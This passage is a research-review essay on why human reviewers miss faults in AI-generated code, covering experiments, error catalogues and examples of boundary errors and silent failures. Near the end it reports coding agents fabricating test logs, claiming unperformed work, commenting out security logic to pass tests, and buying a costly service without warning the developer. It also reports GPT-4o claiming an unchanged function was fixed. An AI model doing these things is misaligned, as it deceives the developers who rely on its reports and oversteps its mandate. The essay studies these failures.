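| 1 in 50 | 4% | 19 | 39% | 12 |

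As a code generator improves, a reader who considers missing a fault and objecting to correct code equally bad catches a much smaller share of the faults, but far fewer get through because the generator makes fewer. If the reader counts a miss as ten times worse, about as many faults get through when one function in twenty is faulty as when one in five is, and almost all the benefit is in fewer objections. Real readers will not set their threshold for objecting exactly where this simple model puts it, but the model shows that a better code generator need not reduce the number of errors that get through review by nearly the same proportion as it reduces the number it makes.

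The frequency of each kind of fault may matter as well as the overall frequency of faults. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Code can have many kinds of fault, and each could be very rare even where faults as a whole are fairly common.

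There are good reasons to doubt how far this carries over to code review. Someone searching an image takes seconds and gives a yes-or-no answer, while a reviewer may spend half an hour on a change and leave ten comments. Code reviewers also often learn of a missed fault weeks later or never. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when observers learned after each image whether they had been right. They also describe two recent experiments, on road hazards and on cancerous blood cells, in which rare targets caused no reliable shift when observers got no feedback.

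In sorting tasks without feedback, people can instead widen a category as its members become rarer. A reviewer who did this would object to smaller and smaller things as real errors disappeared, and so raise more false alarms.

Caruso and colleagues combined only visual search experiments, so applying the rarity effect to code is an extrapolation. Still, it is a reason for caution about experiments in which half the functions are faulty, because people may find more errors there than they would at work, where most of the code they read is correct.

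### The missing signs of a careless author

Experienced reviewers slow down when they see confusing names, leftover debugging lines or tangled conditions, which suggest that the author was careless or in a hurry. Unlike the other explanations, this one did not come from a founding experiment. It rests on the argument that a warning sign is useful only if it appears more often in faulty code than in correct code.

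Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of the functions people write are faulty, and that 60% of the faulty functions look clumsy, compared with 20% of the correct ones. A clumsy function then has a 43% chance of being faulty and a tidy one 11%, so it makes sense for a reviewer to spend most of their time on the clumsy ones. Now suppose a model also gets 20% of its functions wrong, but nearly all its functions look tidy, whether or not they are correct. A tidy function from the model then has about a 20% chance of being faulty, almost twice what the reviewer would expect from experience with code written by people.

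This differs from the effect of ease of reading. In the trivia experiment, the colour of the text was never related to whether a statement was true. Tidiness may well have been a useful sign of correctness in human code, and the reviewer's mistake is to keep relying on it when reading generated code. Losing a useful sign also lowers d′, the reviewer's ability to tell correct code from faulty code.

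Practitioners believe that polished code gets less scrutiny. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) uses developers' comments to build a theory of review, and calls the clean, conventional look of generated code "surface plausibility". One developer wrote that when people see a polished block, "they assume it's safe unless something obvious jumps out". The hypothesis is that surface plausibility makes reviews shallower and so less effective. It is based on opinions, without measurements of how many errors reviewers detect.

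Real pull requests offer some indirect evidence. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that AI agents wrote more redundant code than human developers, meaning new code that does the same job as existing code in a different form. Yet reviewers commented less negatively on the agents' pull requests. The paper concludes that plausible-looking code can mask poor design. That may be right, but reviewers might also be less negative for other reasons, such as seeing no point in criticising a machine. Redundant code can also work correctly, so the finding offers little evidence about code that produces wrong results.

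Reviewers could learn new warning signs to replace the old ones. Improta and colleagues advise reviewers not to look only for excessive complexity, because generated code is often compact and regular. If the missing lines are often error handling and input checks, as they suspect, a short function might need closer review.

### Code that nobody had to understand

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) combines several of these explanations and adds another. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change probably won't work. Spinellis calls this a control gate. An AI-generated change can already work and pass all its tests, so nothing checks whether the person approving it understands it. That person has to judge their own understanding, and the illusion of explanatory depth suggests that people do this badly.

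Spinellis argues that fluency makes the problem worse. People make mistakes in many ways, such as through slips, overload and misread requirements, and a reviewer who thinks differently from the author has a fair chance of noticing them. A language model picks probable tokens, so its faulty code looks plausible. Automation bias further reduces checking. He expects junior programmers to be most at risk, because people with little skill in a task tend to overrate their performance.

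The essay is an argument from psychology and contains no measurements of programmers. Its central point also applies better to authors than to reviewers. Someone reviewing a colleague's pull request never had to pass the gate either, and could always approve a change they only thought they understood. But the colleague would usually have understood the code, and when an agent writes it, there may be nobody who does. Developers quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* complain that they have to reconstruct the intent behind generated code before they can check it.

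It is plausible that junior programmers miss more faults in generated code than experienced ones do, but there is little evidence for this so far. In the JavaScript experiment, comments raised adoption about equally at all levels of expertise, and in the other experiment, advanced programmers relied on beacons more than novices did. Neither experiment asked people to find faults in generated code, so the prediction could still be right.

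## Experiments in which people look for errors in generated code

To test whether people miss faults in generated code, researchers in five experiments gave participants some and recorded what they did with it. Four of the experiments, published between 2022 and 2024, used errors that the models had made themselves, and one from 2026 mixed natural errors with planted ones. Most of the participants were students, and all the models are well behind the current best. The experiments measured outcomes related to detection, such as whether people finished a task, repaired a fault or left it in the code they handed in, but none reported both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate.

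### Faulty suggestions during programming

In *Expectation vs. Experience*, Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022) watched 24 people, all but one of them university students, use an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. Each person had 20 minutes for one Python task with Copilot and 20 minutes for another with ordinary autocomplete, which offers one token at a time. The tasks were to delete two columns from a data file, collect the links from a web page and plot sales figures. Any errors in the suggestions were Copilot's own, and the paper doesn't mention warning participants about them. Participants could search the web and run their code.

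Participants failed 5 of the 24 tasks with Copilot and 2 of the 24 with autocomplete, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Three of the five Copilot failures began with faulty code that it had generated. In all three, the participant recognised the error but underestimated how long it would take to fix. One of them was still trying to correct a text pattern that Copilot had suggested for picking out links when the time ran out.

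The recordings showed signs of weak checking elsewhere too. Vaithilingam and colleagues counted eight instances of over-reliance, including a participant who accepted a suggestion with the words "I guess I will take its word". Another accepted code without knowing exactly what it did and planned to work that out later. Some participants later found errors in code they had accepted and spent a long time debugging it. But Vaithilingam and colleagues do not report how many of the eight suggestions were wrong, or how many faulty suggestions participants saw in total, so readers cannot calculate what share participants caught.

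In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) traced faulty suggestions into finished programs. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C. Half the students got suggestions from a Codex model as they typed. The instructions explained how to accept or reject a suggestion, and all the students had a set of basic tests. Three of the researchers read the finished code for security faults and identified the origin of each fault in the assisted students' code.

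Of the 564 faults they traced, 36% came from suggestions that a student had accepted: 16% from suggestions left unchanged and 20% from suggestions the student had edited without removing the fault. The model had supplied about 34% of the lines, so surviving faults were roughly as common in its lines as in the students' own. This is some evidence that, at least for this model and these students, people don't let through far more errors in generated code than in code they write themselves.

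One fault turned up so often that Sandoval and colleagues could trace it from the first suggestion to the final file. The list must store each item's name. A safe function copies the name, while the faulty version stores only the memory address where the rest of the program keeps it. The list then works until the program frees that memory for something else, after which the name may turn into garbage. Simple tests can easily miss this because they may never free the memory.

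The paper lists 24 assisted students whose finished code contained this fault. Its figures for each student add up to 230 times that the model offered the faulty code and 53 times that the students accepted it. Twenty of the 24 accepted it at least once. Six of these twenty ended up with fewer copies of the fault than they had accepted, so they may have removed a few before finishing.

Students turned down 177 of 230 faulty suggestions, but they may not have noticed the faults. The tool made a suggestion whenever the student stopped typing for three-quarters of a second, and it often repeated itself. One student got the faulty code 69 times. Students may have ignored most suggestions, good and bad alike, and the paper does not compare how often they turned down each kind. The researchers also started from finished files that contained the fault, which excluded any student who spotted and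 refused it every time. The share of faulty suggestions that survives therefore can't be calculated from these figures.

It can also be hard to tell whether an error came from the student or the model, because a model that continues existing text tends to repeat the mistakes in it. In seven of the 24 cases, the fault appeared first in the student's code, and in five of those the model then suggested it too.

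### Code handed over for checking

In both of those experiments, people dealt with errors as they came up while writing programs, whereas a reviewer usually gets code that someone else has finished. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the reviewer's situation. Its 28 participants came from a university, were mostly students, and had been programming for an average of 5.5 years. Twelve had only just finished an introductory course in Java, the language used in the experiment.

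All participants got the same three projects: a program that finds the cheapest path through a grid of numbers, a calculator app, and a system for managing a zoo. Copilot had written nine pieces of these projects, with 12 errors in total. The researchers had chosen prompts that would lead Copilot to make different types of errors, so the errors were Copilot's own but not a natural sample. In the zoo project, for instance, the code for creating a lion gave it the wrong default conservation status and handled feathers instead of setting a fur colour.

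The researchers asked all participants to validate and repair the code, so everyone knew to look for problems. They told a randomly chosen half that Copilot had written the code and gave the other half no information about its source. Participants received written instructions and had 20 minutes for each project. They could run the code and ask Copilot for help, but they couldn't browse the internet. The researchers measured the share of the 12 errors that each person repaired.

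People who knew the source repaired 57.7% of the errors on average (97 of 168), and people who did not repaired 44.6% (75 of 168). The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.042), and with 14 people in each group, replacing two or three participants could have changed that. The informed group did better on eight of the errors, equally well on three and worse on one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same 14 people in each group attempted all 12 errors, and a group that happened to have stronger participants would tend to do better on most of them.

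Even so, the informed group found and fixed more errors, reported more effort, and spent longer looking at the code and its comments (254 seconds per project against 207). Knowing the source seems to have made these participants more careful. If they had trusted the code more because a machine had written it, they should have found fewer errors. A much larger experiment, with 385 developers, bears on the same question.

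Another possible explanation is that Copilot helped the informed group more with the repairs. That group used it almost twice as often during this stage (11.2 times per project against 6.1, p = 0.093), perhaps because being told about Copilot reminded them that it was there. Previous experience with the tool can't explain the difference, since ten people in each group had never used it. Tang and colleagues did not record separately when a participant first noticed an error, so it is hard to tell whether the result came from better scrutiny or more help from Copilot.

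Of the 14 people who were not told the source, 11 said afterwards that they had not realised a model wrote the code, even though they had just had a tutorial on Copilot and it was running in the same editor. If readers can't infer the source in those conditions, many probably won't infer it from an ordinary pull request either, so any benefit from knowing would depend on someone telling them.

### What participants said about style and logic

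In the interviews, 11 of Tang's 28 participants said the code had good style and was easy to read, in some cases better than code written by people. They mentioned descriptive names and detailed comments. Some complained about repetition, such as nearly identical code for every button on the calculator.

Participants had a lower opinion of Copilot's logic. One thought that people were more likely to slip on details and Copilot on the overall logic, and said they would look for errors in the logic. Others called the lion with feathers "ridiculous". These comments fit the idea that generated code can look better than it works, but participants were generalising from 12 errors that the researchers had picked. If the prompts had produced more mistakes in small details, the same people might have called Copilot careless.

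One of the errors, in the path-finding project, was a series of `if` statements that Copilot had written instead of a general solution. They returned the right answers for the sample inputs in the instructions, but such code fails on almost all other inputs. Four participants said it had confused them. One had assumed that the fixed numbers had some special meaning, and only later realised that they were copied from the example output.

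This participant gave the code the benefit of the doubt and looked for a reason that didn't exist. That's often sensible when a person wrote the code, because strange code may be there to meet a requirement the reader doesn't know about. Another participant complained that you can ask a colleague what they had in mind, but can't find out how Copilot arrived at its code.

Unfamiliar mistakes can also be easier to see. One participant said that when debugging their own code they would fall into the same traps again, whereas Copilot approached the problem from a different angle. This is the opposite of the argument that people find machine errors harder to notice. Both effects could be real, depending on whether the reader might have made the same mistake as the model.

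The repair rates do not show how often people noticed errors, partly because several participants deleted large parts of the code and wrote their own, which can remove an error the person never noticed. One participant discarded the entire calculator layout. The experiment also could not count false alarms, because every piece of code contained at least one error.

### Analyses that answer the wrong question

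Errors in data analysis are often mistakes about what the data mean, and the code may be valid Python. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), 22 people with data analysis experience at a large software company checked work by Code Interpreter, an OpenAI tool that wrote and ran code to answer questions about a dataset. They included software engineers, programme managers and a finance manager, and 13 knew at most the basics of programming.

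The researchers began with 660 questions about 70 datasets. They took 50 that GPT-4 got wrong, favouring complex ones, and found that Code Interpreter also failed on 22 of these. From the 22 they chose eight for the main experiment, and added two questions that the tool had answered correctly. Here are some of the errors:

- Asked for the five top-rated Nivea products, the code left out everything listed under the brand "Nivea Men".
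- Asked how many flights arrive in a city, it counted rows of bookings, so a flight with several bookings counted several times.
- Asked which hotels had fallen in a ranking since 2021, it read a column called "2021" as the old rank, when the column was only a yes-or-no marker.

All of this code ran and produced a reasonable-looking table. Participants saw the code, an explanation in English, the original data and the results of the intermediate steps. They had no tests and could not ask the tool a follow-up question. The researchers had told them that code that runs may still misread the data, and had put an error in the practice task to make them vigilant. Participants were under no pressure to finish quickly.

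The researchers recorded how people checked, but did not report how many errors the participants found. In 41 of the 52 checks, the participant began by using the tool's explanation or code to follow what it had done. People often turned to the data only once something looked wrong. For example, one person noticed that "Jurassic World" appeared in a list of Bollywood films, and another thought that 2,800 flights in a day was a lot.

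Starting with the code is a problem if the code also determines what the reader expects to see. One participant used the tool's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be, then accepted the answer because it matched. The expectation contained the same mistake as the code. Another was sceptical of the flight figures at first, then compared the explanation and the code with the data and decided that the result looked more or less right. Both participants put real effort into checking, but they needed expectations that did not come from the code, such as a count of a few rows by hand.

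The paper's appendix lists every check. By a rough count, people noticed a possible problem in 28 of the 39 checks of faulty analyses (72%) and in 6 of the 13 checks of correct ones (46%). If we treat these as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, d′ is about 0.7, close to the 0.6 estimated earlier for programmers judging generated assertions. That would mean people could tell faulty analyses from correct ones, but not well.

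This count has large caveats. A participant could have raised a concern about something other than the actual error, or raised one and then dismissed it, and the list does not separate final verdicts of "right" from "wrong". With only 13 checks of correct analyses, the difference between 72% and 46% could also be chance. I would rely more on the finding that participants recorded no concern at all in 11 of the 39 faulty cases, even though they had a warning, plenty of time and all the data.

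Checking without tests is also common in practice. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 accounts from scientists who program, each describing one task done with AI and how the scientist had judged the result. About 53% mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person. The scientists' confidence in their checking was not reliably linked to which checks they described. The true figures could be higher, since people may leave routine steps out of a short written answer, but many of these scientists probably relied on little besides their own judgement.

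### Natural and planted errors in one course

At the other extreme, students in the Auckland course could see from a failing test that the code was wrong. Of the 1,037 students enrolled, 917 took part, and Pădurean and colleagues analysed 2,636 sessions, each covering one student's work on one problem. The five problems ranged from counting the negative numbers in an array to adding binary numbers, and students got credit for solving two. The warning at the start also included an instruction to read the model's code carefully and edit it where necessary.

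The interface did not tell students whether an error was natural or planted. The model produced 440 distinct planted errors across the five problems, not counting differences in names and layout. One common error doubled a count by adding 2 instead of 1 for each negative number. Another left out the counter's starting value, so in C the count starts from whatever is in memory.

One fault planted in the binary addition problem changes a single operator. In each column, the program adds two binary digits and the carry from the previous column, which gives a sum between 0 and 3. The new carry should be `sum / 2`, rounded down, but the faulty version uses `sum % 2`, the remainder. The two expressions agree for sums of 0 and 3, but the faulty code carries when the sum is 1, which it shouldn't, and fails to carry when the sum is 2. The line looks natural because `sum % 2` is also the correct expression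 for the digit to write in each column.

Pădurean and colleagues measured whether a student's first response to an error succeeded. It did so for 89.9% of planted errors and 51.2% of natural ones. However, a "response" could be either a new prompt or an edit by hand, and the two need separate treatment:

| First response | Success after a planted error | Success after a natural error |
|---|---|---|
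| New prompt | 87.7% | 43.3% |
| Edit by hand | 92.2% | 63.3% |
| Any response | 89.9% | 51.2% |

A new prompt counted as successful if the model's next program would have passed the tests before the system planted another fault in it. After a planted error, the model had already solved the problem once, so a student who prompted again without reading the code would usually succeed by this measure. Only the edits are evidence that students could repair a program, and while editing they could run the tests as often as they liked before sending another prompt.

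Planted errors needed much smaller edits than natural ones. Students were more likely to edit the code by hand after a planted error (68% against 45%) and less likely to write a new prompt. In a small sample of the prompts that followed a first natural error, about three in ten corrected the function's signature (its name, inputs or output). Some natural errors therefore occurred because students had not asked for the right function, and these had little in common with a subtle error in code that does nearly everything right.

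The natural and planted errors also came from different mixes of problems. Binary addition, the hardest problem, supplied about 16% of the first natural errors but less than 1% of the first planted ones, because the model seldom produced a correct program to plant a fault in. This can't explain the whole gap in success, because the gap also appeared within each of the other four problems. But it is another reason not to treat the figures as a comparison of difficulty. Neither 90% nor 51% is an estimate of the share of errors these students would have found by reading.

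### The five experiments compared

| Study | People | Errors | Warning | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaithilingam and colleagues | 24, mostly students | Copilot's own | None reported | Could run code | 5 of 24 tasks failed, 3 after faulty suggestions |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students, half with AI | Codex's own | None reported | Basic tests | 36% of faults in assisted code came from suggestions |
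| Tang and colleagues | 28, mostly students | 12 by Copilot, drawn out by chosen prompts | Asked to validate and repair | Could run code | 58% repaired if told the source, 45% if not |
| *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* | 22 analysts | Code Interpreter's own, selected | Yes, with a faulty practice task | None, but full data | Concern noted in 28 of 39 faulty and 6 of 13 correct cases |
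| Pădurean and colleagues | 917 students | Natural and planted | Yes | Failing tests shown | First response worked for 51% of natural and 90% of planted errors |

The percentages in the last column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the studies. In the three experiments where people received code to check or repair, most of that code was faulty: all of it in Tang's, three-quarters in the analysts' checks, and about nine in ten of the first programs in Auckland. If the rarity effect applies to code, this will have made participants look better at finding errors than they would be if faulty code were rarer.

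### Using planted errors to study natural ones

Planted errors are most useful for comparing groups of readers who all get the same errors. Tang's result about provenance relies on this kind of comparison, even though the researchers chose which errors to include. Experimenters can learn a lot from planted errors about whether comments, labels or time pressure affect detection, provided the effect isn't specific to the kind of error planted.

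The detection rate generalizes much less well, because it depends on which faults the experimenter picks. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) provides an example, though its reviewer was an AI, Claude, rather than a person. The first set of planted errors came from textbooks and included an off-by-one error in pagination and a leap-year function that lacked the century rule. Claude found all five in every run.

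The second set broke conventions that a reader could not infer from the code. One function divided an insurance premium by a fixed 365 days where the convention was to use the actual number of days. Another called for aircraft maintenance only after both flight hours and flight cycles had reached their limits, when either should have been enough. Detection now ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the fault. People may differ from Claude in which faults they find hard, but a programmer who has never heard of a convention can't notice that the code breaks it. An experimenter could get almost any detection rate by changing the mixture of faults.

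The way experimenters confirm a planted fault can also bias the mix of faults. The Auckland system used a planted fault only if it made the code fail the hidden tests. That was sensible for teaching, but a team running the same tests would have caught every one of those faults before review. The natural errors that reach a reviewer are often ones the tests missed. To imitate them, an experimenter would have to plant faults that a project's existing tests miss, then use an extra input to show that the code is wrong.

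Natural errors do not automatically solve this problem. Tang and colleagues used prompts that they knew would produce errors, and the analysts' questions were a handful left after several rounds of selection. Both sets contain mistakes that models actually made, but neither shows how common such mistakes were. Newer models make different mistakes, so these examples are a poor guide to what a current coding agent gets wrong after running its own tests.

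An experimenter could combine the advantages of planted and natural errors by collecting faulty programs that a current model has written, making the smallest repair that fixes each one, and showing some readers the original and others the repaired version. The two versions would differ only in the fault, as with a planted error, but the fault would be one that a model really made. The method works only for errors with a small repair, so it would leave out programs that took the wrong approach. The median edit in Auckland was 24 characters, which suggests that a fair number of natural errors might qualify, although more than a third of the students who edited a program by hand did not get it to work.

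## Off-by-one errors, missed edge cases and silent failures

Detection rates depend heavily on the mix of faults, so it matters which faults generated code contains and what a reader needs in order to spot each one. Two catalogues help identify the faults.

### What the catalogues count

Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, sorted the mistakes of three early code models: CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex. The models had to write Python functions from open-source projects, given only the first line and the docstring, a short description that programmers put at the top of a function. The researchers sampled 333 programs from 1,997 that had failed the tests. Two people labelled each program separately and agreed on more than three-quarters of them, and a third helped to settle the rest. They ended up with ten patterns:

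| Pattern | All three models | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of the task | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Missing corner case (an edge case) | 15.3% | 23.5% |
| Silly mistake, such as the same statement in both branches of an `if` | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| Hallucinated object | 9.6% | 10.5% |
| Incomplete code | 9.6% | 9.8% |
| Wrong attribute | 8.6% | 8.5% |
| A step nobody asked for | 8.1% | 11.8% |
| Code that fits only the example in the prompt | 6.5% | 7.2% |
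| Syntax error | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Wrong input type | 5.9% | 2.6% |

The paper presents these percentages as shares of programs, but they must be shares of labels, because they add up to 100% even though 38% of the programs had more than one label. About 31% of the programs contained a misinterpretation and about 23% a missing corner case.

Codex was the strongest of the three models, and missing corner cases made up a larger share of its faults than of the others'. Better models may make fewer mistakes overall but have a larger share of subtle ones among those that remain, although three old models are thin evidence for a trend. Every program in the sample had failed a test, so the catalogue contains no faults that the tests missed.

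The review by Gao and colleagues is much broader. They started with 1,444 papers and kept 126, leaving out preprints and papers mainly about security. Of those 126, 83% reported functional bugs (wrong results or wrong features), 59% reported stability bugs (such as poor error handling, slowness or code that is hard to maintain), and 48% reported syntax bugs.

These percentages count studies, so a paper that found one syntax error gets the same weight as one that found a thousand, and the percentages don't measure what share of bugs are syntax bugs. OpenAI's GPT models appear in 108 of the 126 studies, while Claude and Gemini each appear in fewer than one in ten. A reviewer therefore can't use either catalogue to estimate how often a current coding agent makes each kind of mistake.

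A reviewer may be better served by sorting the faults according to what it takes to see them:

| Kind of fault | What reading can reveal | What running can reveal | What the reviewer has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary error | The faulty line, if the reader tries a boundary value | A wrong result, if a test uses a boundary value | The exact rule at the boundary |
| Missed edge case | No wrong line, only a gap | A wrong result, if a test includes the case | That the case exists |
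| Silent failure | Often the line that hides the problem | Little, because the program finishes normally | What should happen when something goes wrong |
| Change of meaning | A difference, if the reader compares old and new code | Differences on the inputs tried | What the old code did |
| Intent error | Nothing, from the code alone | A result that looks fine | What the user wanted |

This table is an inference from what the faults look like. Researchers have measured how often some of these faults get past tests, but none of the human-reader experiments described so far compared how often people miss each kind.

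### Boundary errors

The faulty `page_count` line, `n // size + 1`, is wrong only when `n` is an exact multiple of the page size. At 10 items a page, that is one input in ten, so five random tests have a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of missing the fault. Getting that chance below 5% takes 29 random tests, but a single test at an exact multiple always finds the fault.

Random testing becomes less effective as pages get larger. With *s* items a page, the probability that *k* random tests all miss the fault is (1 − 1/*s*)^*k*, so a tester needs about 3*s* tests to be 95% sure of finding it. At 50 items a page, that means 149 tests, and five would miss the fault 90% of the time.

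People don't pick test values at random. They will find the fault by accident if they try 100 items because the answer is easy to work out, but will miss it if they try only 25 to see a part-filled page. The standard advice is to test at each boundary and on either side of it. For `page_count`, that might mean testing 0, 1, 9, 10 and 11 items, and the function gives wrong answers for 0 and 10.

Boundary errors are fairly easy for a careful reader to find, because the fault is on a visible line and substituting a single value reveals it, if the reader thinks to try. Claude always found the planted pagination error in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, but no comparable figure exists for people.

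Two boundary errors can also cancel out. Suppose the code that calls `page_count` passes the zero-based index of the last item instead of the number of items. For 30 items it passes 29, and `29 // 10 + 1` is 3, which is correct. The two mistakes together give the right answer for every number of items, including zero. A reviewer who corrects only `page_count` will break a working program.

*Tricky²* (Granger, Khati and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of contest programs for studying code that contains both human and model errors. GPT-5 and a smaller open model each added one error to thousands of programs, some of which already contained a human mistake. In a small trial with 45 programs in each group, a language model repaired programs with both kinds of error less often than programs with only one kind, and repaired none of the C++ programs with both. The automatic checks confirmed only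 that the altered code compiled, so some planted errors may not have changed the program's output.

### Missed edge cases

One of the tasks in the Tambon catalogue asks for a function that checks whether a given host is the local machine. Codex wrote:

```python
def is_local(host):
    return host in ['localhost', '127.0.0.1', '::1']
```

All three entries are correct, but the function is wrong because it leaves out the computer's own name, such as `anna-laptop`, which the project's version looks up and accepts. A reader who checks every character of the Codex version will still miss the fault unless they ask what else a local machine might be called.

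Random tests will easily hit the exact multiples in `page_count`, which make up a tenth of all inputs, but they will almost never produce the machine's own name, which is one of an enormous number of possible strings. A tester would need to have that case in mind to try it.

The project's own version also misses a case that Codex included: `::1`, the local address in IPv6, the newer internet addressing system. The tests happened to check the case that Codex missed and not this one.

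Tambon and colleagues also surveyed 34 practitioners and researchers, who rated how hard each pattern is to diagnose from 1 to 5. Missing corner cases were the only pattern to score above 3. One respondent admitted they would have forgotten about IPv6 themselves. The ratings are opinions, and only about 9% of the people the researchers emailed replied.

Bug fixes can be incomplete in the same way. Chong and colleagues describe a memory leak in libhl, a C library. To fix it, the function had to release a reference in two places, but GPT-4o added the release in only one. The new line was correct, so a reviewer who looked only at the changed lines would have had no reason to object. GPT-4o made 14 such partial fixes in 212 attempts.

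A reviewer who objects to every unhandled case will raise many false alarms. Gao and colleagues reprint a four-line Java method that swaps two elements of a list, and count it as faulty because it doesn't handle positions outside the list. Java already raises an error in that case, and whether the method should do anything more depends on the code that calls it.

### Silent failures

When a program crashes, someone usually investigates. Code fails silently when it meets a problem and carries on as if nothing had happened:

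```python
def price(record):
    try:
        return float(record["price"])
    except Exception:
        return 0.0
```

If a record has no price, or has the price as `12,50` with a comma, the function returns zero and the invoice comes out too low. Any test with a valid record passes. Reading the code is a better way to find this bug than running it, because the last two lines visibly replace every problem with an invented value. But a reader may take the `try` and `except` as signs of a careful programmer, since good code also handles errors.

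Models of 2025 may have produced more silent failures than their predecessors. hapticpaper's *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026) summarises an article in *IEEE Spectrum* by Jamie Twiss, who gave several versions of ChatGPT a bug they could not fix because the code referred to a column that did not exist in the data. Older versions tended to point out the missing column or add checks. Twiss argues that newer assistants have shifted from obvious failures towards code that runs cleanly but is subtly wrong. Here, for instance, code could avoid the crash by using row numbers in place of the missing column, and nothing in the output would show it. The test was small and those models are no longer current, so it supports a warning about this kind of failure better than a claim of general decline.

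Code fitted to the example in a prompt, like the path-finding program in Tang's experiment, can fail silently too. A clearer example is one of the Tambon tasks, which asks for each corner of a polygon together with its two neighbours. The description used a four-sided polygon as its example, and Codex wrote code that builds four groups from fixed positions. For a triangle, this code crashes. For a pentagon, it returns four groups instead of five, gets the last of the four wrong, and gives no error message. The fixed positions are easy to spot when reading the code, but a tester who reuses the example from the description will see only correct output.

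A change that fails to fix a bug can also pass every test. Chong and colleagues could run the project's tests on 56 of GPT-4o's 75 changes to FFmpeg, a large program for processing audio and video, and all 56 passed. Two researchers then compared each change with the human version and traced what it would do with inputs that triggered the original bug. They judged only 10 of the 75 changes correct, so at least 46 of the 56 that passed were wrong.

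The tests missed so much because many of the real fixes had come without new tests. The existing tests checked only that the change broke nothing else, so a program left unchanged would still pass them. Eight of the 75 FFmpeg attempts left the code unchanged. In another project, GPT-4o returned a faulty function unchanged and stated that the bug was fixed. Someone who relies on the test results and the model's message can miss an empty change that a reviewer would notice.

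*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) screened 16,586 GitHub issues about coding models and tools and confirmed 547 safety failures in ordinary use. In 86, an agent reported doing something with no evidence that it had. In 53, it fabricated evidence, such as a test log, and in 50 it presented flawed or unchecked work with great confidence. These counts can overlap.

In one case, an agent got past failing tests by commenting out security logic. In another, a developer asked for a database for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade service at $375 a month without warning the developer, who found out six months later from a $2,400 bill. These reports all come from people who eventually noticed the problem, so they can't be used to estimate how many silent failures go unnoticed.

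*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs in which seven agent frameworks repaired code from two security datasets, and confirmed silent failures in 170, or about 17%. Tests and review by a language model were not enough to catch them. The figure applies to security repairs and automated checks, and it is unknown how many of the 170 a human reviewer would have caught.

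### Changes of meaning in rewritten code

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. Reviewers of refactored code have an advantage over other reviewers because the old code is a complete specification. The new version should give the same result as the old one on every valid input.

*LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (Schneier, 2025) recounts a 2025 outage at sketch.dev, which makes an AI coding tool. During a refactoring, a model moved a block of code from one file to another and changed a `break` to `continue`. In a loop, `break` stops the repetition, while `continue` goes straight to the next round. The changed word followed a statement that logged an error, so instead of logging the error and stopping, the program looped forever and crashed the system.

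A language model that moves code without a copying tool has to rewrite it token by token, and it can make a mistake at any token. The reviewer sees deleted lines in one file and new lines in another, and both look like normal code. For example, a mistaken `continue` after a logged error looks ordinary, and the usual tests may never trigger the error that leads to that line.

A diff of the two blocks would have shown the changed word. According to a comment under Schneier's post, the company's fix was to let the model copy and paste. Schneier thinks such patches can fix this exact failure but that the larger problem is much harder. The next example supports him, because the models there were supposed to change the code.

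In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six models to simplify or speed up short Python programs from three benchmarks. The prompt told the models to return the code unchanged if they could not improve it safely. The researchers then compared the outputs of the old and new versions on 1,000 to 2,000 generated inputs, a method called differential fuzzing.

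Of the 3,538 rewritten programs that compiled and finished in time, 933 (26%) gave a different output from the original at least once. The rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. All six models are well behind the current best. The benchmarks' own tests missed 202 of the 933 (about 22%). If every equivalent program passed its tests, as it should have, about 7% of the programs that passed were not equivalent to the originals.

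Having more tests per problem made no visible difference to detection. The APPS benchmark averages 21 tests per problem and MBPP averages 3, yet the tests in each missed about 22% of the changed programs. If the tests were independent random inputs and each fault affected one input in ten, 3 tests would miss 73% of the faults and 21 tests would miss 11%. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the APPS tests check much the same thing. The programs in APPS are also more complex, so their faults may affect rarer inputs.

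Differential fuzzing can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one input in 10,000, 2,000 random inputs will miss it 82% of the time, so the true share of changed programs was probably somewhat higher than 26%. The method took a lot of manual work to set up. *DIFUZZI* (2026) describes a tool to automate that work.

Errors are harder to judge when code is translated into another language, because it may not be clear what the old code meant. Trail of Bits' December 2025 essay *Can chatbots craft correct code?* gives the example of a C function that returns `n + 1`. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 all translated it into a Python function that returns `n + 1`. An integer in C has a maximum, commonly 2,147,483,647, and C does not define what happens when a program adds 1 to it. Python gives the next number. The essay faults all three models for missing this difference.

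The complaint about the missing warning is fair, but it doesn't show that the translation is wrong. The Python function gives the same result as the C function wherever C defines one. The difference matters only if the old program relied on what its compiler did at the maximum, and as the essay points out, no translator could know that from the function alone.

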